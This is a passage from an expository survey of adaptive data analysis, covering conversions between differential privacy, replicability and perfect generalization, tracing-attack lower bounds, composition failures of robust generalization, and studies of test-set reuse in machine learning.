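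Bun and colleagues proved that for any task with finitely many possible outputs, an algorithm with one of the three properties can be turned into an algorithm with either of the others. A task here assigns each population a set of good outputs, and the algorithm must find one of them with high probability. This definition covers learning, estimation and hypothesis testing.

The conversion takes a private algorithm that needs n points, collects about n² points, ignoring logarithmic factors, and runs the algorithm on a random n of them. Each point is used with probability about 1/n, so ε falls by a factor of about n. This offsets the loss of √(n²) = n from comparing whole samples. A 2016 result of Rogers, Roth, Smith and Thakkar then implies that the output has low max-information. Bun and colleagues show that low max-information implies *one-way* perfect generalization, which guarantees only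 the first of the two inequalities in the definition. No set of outputs is much more likely under the algorithm than under the simulator, but some may be much less likely.

The next step uses *correlated sampling* to get from similar distributions to identical outputs. Two people each have a probability distribution over the same finite set, and they share a long list of random pairs, each consisting of an element of the set and a number between 0 and 1. Each person takes the element from the first pair whose number is below the probability that their own distribution gives that element. This gives each person a correct draw from their own distribution. If the distributions differ by at most d in the probability of any event, the two people disagree with probability at most 2d/(1 + d). For example, if one distribution gives heads with probability 50% and the other with 60%, they disagree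 at most about 18% of the time, compared with 50% if they flipped separate coins.

Two further conversions turn a replicable algorithm into a private one and into one that perfectly generalizes in both directions. The first splits a larger dataset into parts and runs the replicable algorithm on each part with the same random coin flips. Most runs give the same output and each data point affects only one run, so a standard private method can select the most common output. The second tries several sequences of coin flips, runs the algorithm with each sequence on many fresh samples, and picks randomly among the most common outputs, strongly favoring the most frequent. Both conversions increase the sample size only by factors that depend on the desired parameters.

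The hospitals in the earlier example can use this equivalence. If they all run the same replicable algorithm with shared randomness, most of them get the same answer, and privately selecting the most common answer protects each hospital's entire dataset. This takes only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε hospitals, but each hospital needs nearly the square of the number of records that would be enough to protect single patients.

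Bun and colleagues say that their result resolves the 2016 open question about δ above zero for finite output sets. It does so for tasks, since every task a private algorithm can do can also be done by some perfectly generalizing algorithm with about the square of the number of samples. For the private algorithm itself, they prove only one-way perfect generalization with small parameters. In that result, if ε is small and δ is well below ε/n², ε grows by a factor of order √n, as Cummings and colleagues had suspected. To get both inequalities with a small δ, Bun and colleagues replace the algorithm with another one. Their proof therefore does not fully answer the original question, which was about both inequalities for the same algorithm.

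### The costs of conversion

The near-quadratic increase in data is unavoidable in general. Suppose each data point consists of one flip from each of d coins, and the task is to estimate every coin's bias to a fixed accuracy. Without any stability requirement, about log(d) data points are enough. A private algorithm needs about √d, and Bun and colleagues proved that a replicable or perfectly generalizing one needs about d, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 coins, ignoring constants and logarithms, a private algorithm needs 100 data points and a replicable or perfectly generalizing one needs 10,000.

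Some tasks avoid this penalty. If some hypothesis in a finite class fits the labels perfectly, a replicable learner's sample size can grow as 1/α, where α is the permitted error, just as an ordinary learner's does. With arbitrary labels, every replicable learner's sample size must grow at least as the square of the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

Correlated sampling can also be slow. The list of random pairs may have to be about as long as the set of possible outputs, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Bun and colleagues show that under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can turn every private algorithm into a replicable one. They use an encryption scheme in which anyone can turn one encryption of a bit into a fresh random encryption of the same bit. The data are many encryptions of one unknown bit, and the task is to output any encryption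 of that bit. A private algorithm can essentially pick one of the encryptions at random and re-encrypt it.

An efficient replicable algorithm for this task would break the encryption. With its coins fixed, it would nearly always output one particular encryption of 0 when the bit is 0, and one particular encryption of 1 when the bit is 1. An attacker could find both by encrypting known bits with the public key and running the algorithm on them. To decrypt a secret bit, the attacker could then re-encrypt its ciphertext many times, run the algorithm on the results and check which of the two it outputs. The algorithm that picks a ciphertext from the sample and re-encrypts it also generalizes perfectly, because its output is a random encryption of the bit whichever sample it received. The example therefore separates replicability from both differential privacy and perfect generalization for efficient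 algorithms, but leaves open whether private algorithms can be efficiently converted into perfectly generalizing ones.

Less is known about infinite output sets. Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, studied algorithms whose output distributions on two fresh samples differ little on average, which is essentially perfect generalization with ε = 0. They proved that this is equivalent to replicability when the data domain is countable, even if the output set is infinite. Their conversion keeps the output distribution for every sample the same and changes only how the algorithm uses its random coins. For learning from labelled examples, they also proved an equivalence with differential privacy on countable domains. But that proof does not construct the converted algorithm, and its bound on the sample size is a tower of exponentials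 in the original sample size, whereas Bun and colleagues need only about the square of the original.

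## Limits found after 2016 and how the paper is used today

Kobbi Nissim, one of the paper's five authors, later wrote its most direct follow-up, *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*, with four colleagues. They credit the 2016 paper with naming robust generalization, which they call post hoc generalization. At that time, every general-purpose method for safely reusing a sample relied on this property in its proof. Nissim and his colleagues found that running several robustly generalizing algorithms on the same sample can be unsafe, and that no such algorithm can answer adaptive queries with much less data than noise addition needs.

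### Safe algorithms that are unsafe together

Cummings and colleagues proved that compression learners keep their guarantee when an analyst runs them in sequence. They warned that other robustly generalizing algorithms might lose it, but gave no example. Nissim and colleagues later constructed one using a cipher whose key is the order of the data points.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 different data points, each a string of 50 bits. One algorithm publishes the first 100 points. This is safe on its own, because the other 900 are fresh test data. With 99% probability, any function that somebody builds from the 100 points has a sample average within about 15 percentage points of its population average. In the general construction, the algorithm publishes a much smaller share, and the guarantee comes from the 2016 paper's lemma on publishing a few sample points.

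Another algorithm publishes an encrypted version of the next ten points. The first 100 points arrived in random order, one of 100! (about 2^525) possible orders. The algorithm numbers these orders and uses the number of the actual one as its key. It writes the next ten points as a single 500-bit number, adds the key, and publishes the remainder after division by 100!. Without the key, every remainder is equally likely, whatever points the sample contains. An analyst who sees only this output therefore can't overfit any better than someone who chose a function in advance.

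But anyone who has also seen the first 100 points knows their order, so they can subtract the key and read the next ten points. The order of these 110 points is a long enough key for another eleven, and so on. After 19 such algorithms, all 1,000 points are public, and an analyst can write down a function that is 1 on the sample and 0 almost everywhere else.

In general, the number of algorithms needed grows only as log n. If analysts have limited computing power, two algorithms are enough under standard cryptographic assumptions, because a pseudorandom generator can stretch a short key to cover the rest of the sample. An analyst who combines different methods therefore has to check that the whole combination is safe, or use a narrower property that composes, such as differential privacy.

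### Conditions that survive composition

Katrina Ligett, another of the 2016 authors, and Moshe Shenfeld looked for a condition that is as weak as possible but still composes. Their 2019 paper, *A Necessary and Sufficient Stability Notion for Adaptive Generalization*, considers what an output reveals about a single data point. A randomly chosen sample point has the same distribution as the population before anyone sees the output, but the output may make some values more likely. If an adversary uses the output to choose a function with values between 0 and 1, the largest expected gap it can produce equals the largest change in the probability of any set of values. Ligett and Shenfeld's condition, *local statistical stability*, requires outputs that cause a large change to be rare.

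They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for generalization under adaptive queries, provided the answers are also close to the sample averages. The condition composes because each algorithm must be stable given what earlier outputs have revealed. The cipher fails it because somebody who has seen the first 100 data points can learn ten more from the cipher's output, even though a newcomer would learn nothing from it.

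Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a measure that covers both compression and privacy in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020). They imagine drawing n pairs of data points and flipping a coin for each pair to decide which point goes into the sample. The *conditional mutual information* is the amount of information the algorithm's output gives about the coin flips to someone who already knows all 2n points. The expected gap between sample error and true error is at most √(2I/n), where I is this amount in natural units (one bit is about 0.69).

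Conditional mutual information handles the threshold learner well. The learner's output is a real number with infinitely many digits, so the ordinary mutual information between sample and output can be infinite. But somebody who already knows the 2n points learns only which one the learner kept, which is at most ln(2n) nats of information. A learner that keeps k points reveals at most k·ln(2n) nats, so the resulting bound depends on k and n much as the 2016 bound does. For one kept point out of 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.045. Differential privacy with a small enough ε also guarantees low conditional mutual information. Every class with finite VC dimension has a learner that achieves it when some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels.

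### How much data adaptive queries need

Nissim and colleagues also showed that any robustly generalizing algorithm needs on the order of √k/ε² data points to answer k adaptive statistical queries to within ε. Noise addition needs the same number, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds when data points have at least about k attributes. For algorithms that run in polynomial time, it holds with far fewer attributes, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

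The proof uses a tracing attack, in which the analyst works out from the answers which points are in the sample. The population has 8n/ε equally likely points. For each query, the analyst draws a random number p between 0 and 1 and gives each point the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the true answer is close to p. The analyst encrypts these values with keys contained in the data points, so the algorithm can read them only at its own sample points. If the values in the sample happen to be high, the algorithm's answer a tends to be above p. After each query, the analyst adds (a − p)·(value − p) to every point's score. Outside the sample, these additions average zero, and after k queries a typical score is of order ε√k. Over the whole sample, they add up to a constant times k, or about k/n per point. The last query is the score itself, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Its sample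 average exceeds its population average by about √k/(εn), which is more than ε unless n is at least of order √k/ε².

An October 2026 revision of the paper weakens this bound by a factor of √(log(1/ε)), about 1.7 for ε = 0.05. The original calculation treated the largest possible score as proportional to ε√k, but the attack allows scores as large as order ε√(k·log(1/ε)). The revised proof also covers the case in which the analyst identifies many sample points early. The conclusion is otherwise unchanged.

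Earlier lower bounds are smaller, but they apply to every accurate algorithm, whether or not it generalizes robustly. They come from the tracing attacks that Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman developed in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (2014) and Steinke and Ullman developed in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2015), which Nissim and colleagues later refined. This work implies that answering k queries with error α takes about √k/α data points, and that even a single query takes about 1/α². For 10,000 queries and an error of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these bounds add up to 2,400 points, while noise addition needs 40,000. It was unclear whether better algorithms or better attacks would close the gap.

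Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) closed this gap with a better algorithm in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. They proved that √k/α + 1/α² data points are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and verified their results in the proof-checking language Lean. Noise addition needs √k/α² because the usual theorem requires a total privacy parameter of about α. If a constant privacy parameter were enough, noise addition would need only √k/α, the main term in the new bound.

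The improvement matters most for small errors. The new bound contains an unspecified power of the logarithm of 2k/(αδ), where δ is the failure probability. In the example with 10,000 queries and δ = 0.05, a single factor of this logarithm raises the figure from 2,400 to about 38,000.

For small enough α, the new algorithm uses less data than any accurate and robustly generalizing algorithm can, so it cannot generalize robustly. The tracing attack must then find a function whose sample average differs from its population average by more than α. But when the analyst asks for this function's population average, the algorithm still answers accurately. Robust generalization is therefore sufficient for answering adaptive queries accurately, but not necessary. It is still the relevant guarantee when analysts publish a result and others may compare it with the raw sample averages.

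### Randomness, correlated data and known populations

The threshold learner and other compression learners need no random noise, but the sample size they need for a given gap grows in proportion to the number of learners. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) that a similar limit applies to every deterministic method of answering statistical queries. For a fixed error, randomized algorithms can answer about n² adaptive queries from n data points, but an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic algorithm fail after about n·log(n) queries.

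The analyst keeps a list of all samples that are consistent with the answers so far. Each query is a threshold function on the population's points, which are arranged in a row. Moving the threshold past one point can change the algorithm's answer only if that point is in the sample, and most samples on the list don't contain it. But the answers must rise from about 0 to about 1 as the threshold moves along the row, so at some threshold the algorithm's answer must differ between samples on the list. Asking that query rules out at least a tenth of them. For 1,000 data points, about 94,000 queries are enough to identify the sample.

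This argument assumes that the algorithm sees a query's values only at its sample points. Encrypting the other values, as in the tracing attack, doesn't work because a deterministic algorithm could use the encrypted text as a source of randomness. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, avoided this problem only in special settings. The general proof, which Cohen and colleagues obtained using ChatGPT, hides each population point at a random location in a much larger domain. It also shows that an algorithm with b random bits fails after about n·log(n) + b queries, so answering n² queries takes roughly n² random bits. If the analyst's computing power is limited, a deterministic algorithm can again answer about n² queries by extracting a few random bits from the sample and stretching them with a pseudorandom generator.

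All these results assume that the data points are independent. In 2016, Bassily and Freund allowed correlated data, as long as each query's sample average would be close to its expected value if the analyst had chosen the query in advance. Their algorithm answers only about n queries. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, proved that no algorithm that only adds noise to sample averages can do much better. In their example, 10,000 data points might consist of 100 different values, one from each of 100 groups, with each value repeated 100 times. A query about one group always has a sample average between 0 and 1%, so it satisfies the condition. But every answer carries information about 100 data points, so a version of the tracing attack finds the sample much faster than with independent data.

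Knowing something about the population can help a lot. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes a known reference distribution and a population in which no outcome is more than 1/λ times as likely as under that reference. For example, λ is 1/2 if the analyst knows the distribution of examples but not the rule that labels them. Huh's algorithm answers queries from a model of the data and corrects the model only when an answer differs too much from the sample average. It needs few corrections, so the whole interaction has a short description, and the 2015 argument about short outputs applies.

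The number of data points needed grows only like log(k), where k is the number of queries, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. But the leading term of the bound is log(k/ε)/(λε⁴), which is large when the error ε is small. For λ = 1/2 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, the algorithm needs fewer data points than noise addition, which needs √k/ε², only after about 300 million queries.

If the set X of possible data points is known and not too large, slow algorithms can answer a number of queries exponential in n/√(log|X|) without assuming anything about the population. Cohen and colleagues report that Lyu and Talwar have proved this number to be the best possible. Lyu and Talwar's *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) gives improved lower bounds for adaptive data analysis.

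Rapoport and colleagues cite the 2016 paper in a list of earlier work on adaptive analysis, as does Huh. The paper influenced the newer results most clearly through the work of Nissim and colleagues, whose tracing attack Rapoport and colleagues adapted to correlated data.

### Reused test data in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, usually with exact scores and without any of these protections. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues checked whether such reuse had led to overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants saw their scores on one part of the test data throughout each competition, while another part, used only once, decided the final ranking. A large difference between the two scores would indicate overfitting, but the researchers found little evidence of it.

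In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections, following the original procedures. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newer models' gains should have been smaller on the new images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how the replication had selected its images. They estimated that correcting for this bias reduces the drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

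A leaderboard can still mislead when developers choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, before releasing one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. This bias grows slowly with the number of versions, because the developer chooses among finished models and doesn't use the scores to build a new one.

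The mild overfitting in the Kaggle and ImageNet studies is consistent with the theorems, which describe what the most harmful analyst could do. If researchers had fixed 1,000 models in advance and tested them on ImageNet's usual test set of 50,000 images, all their scores would be within about one percentage point of the models' true accuracy with 95% probability. With yes-or-no labels, the voting attack could use 1,000 exact scores on a set of this size to inflate its own score by about 4.5 points. But the attack submits random guesses and combines them only according to their scores, whereas researchers try to build models that work on new images.

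Successful models also tend to make the same mistakes. Horia Mania and colleagues proved in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that this similarity reduces overfitting, because testing many similar models reveals less about the test set than testing many unrelated ones. They found that ImageNet models agree much more than their accuracies alone would imply.

The number of adaptive steps also matters. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026, first published in 2024) describes a tool that computes an upper bound on how many successive queries in an analysis program depend on earlier answers. The voting attack has two such rounds, the 250 scores and then the vote. In a similar test with 400 attributes, splitting the data between the two rounds gave the smallest error, while in an analysis with 400 rounds, adding Gaussian noise reduced the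 error. If the analyst in the voting example used 500 data points for the scores and the other 500 for the vote, the vote's measured accuracy would be within about 6 percentage points of the true 50%, with 95% probability.
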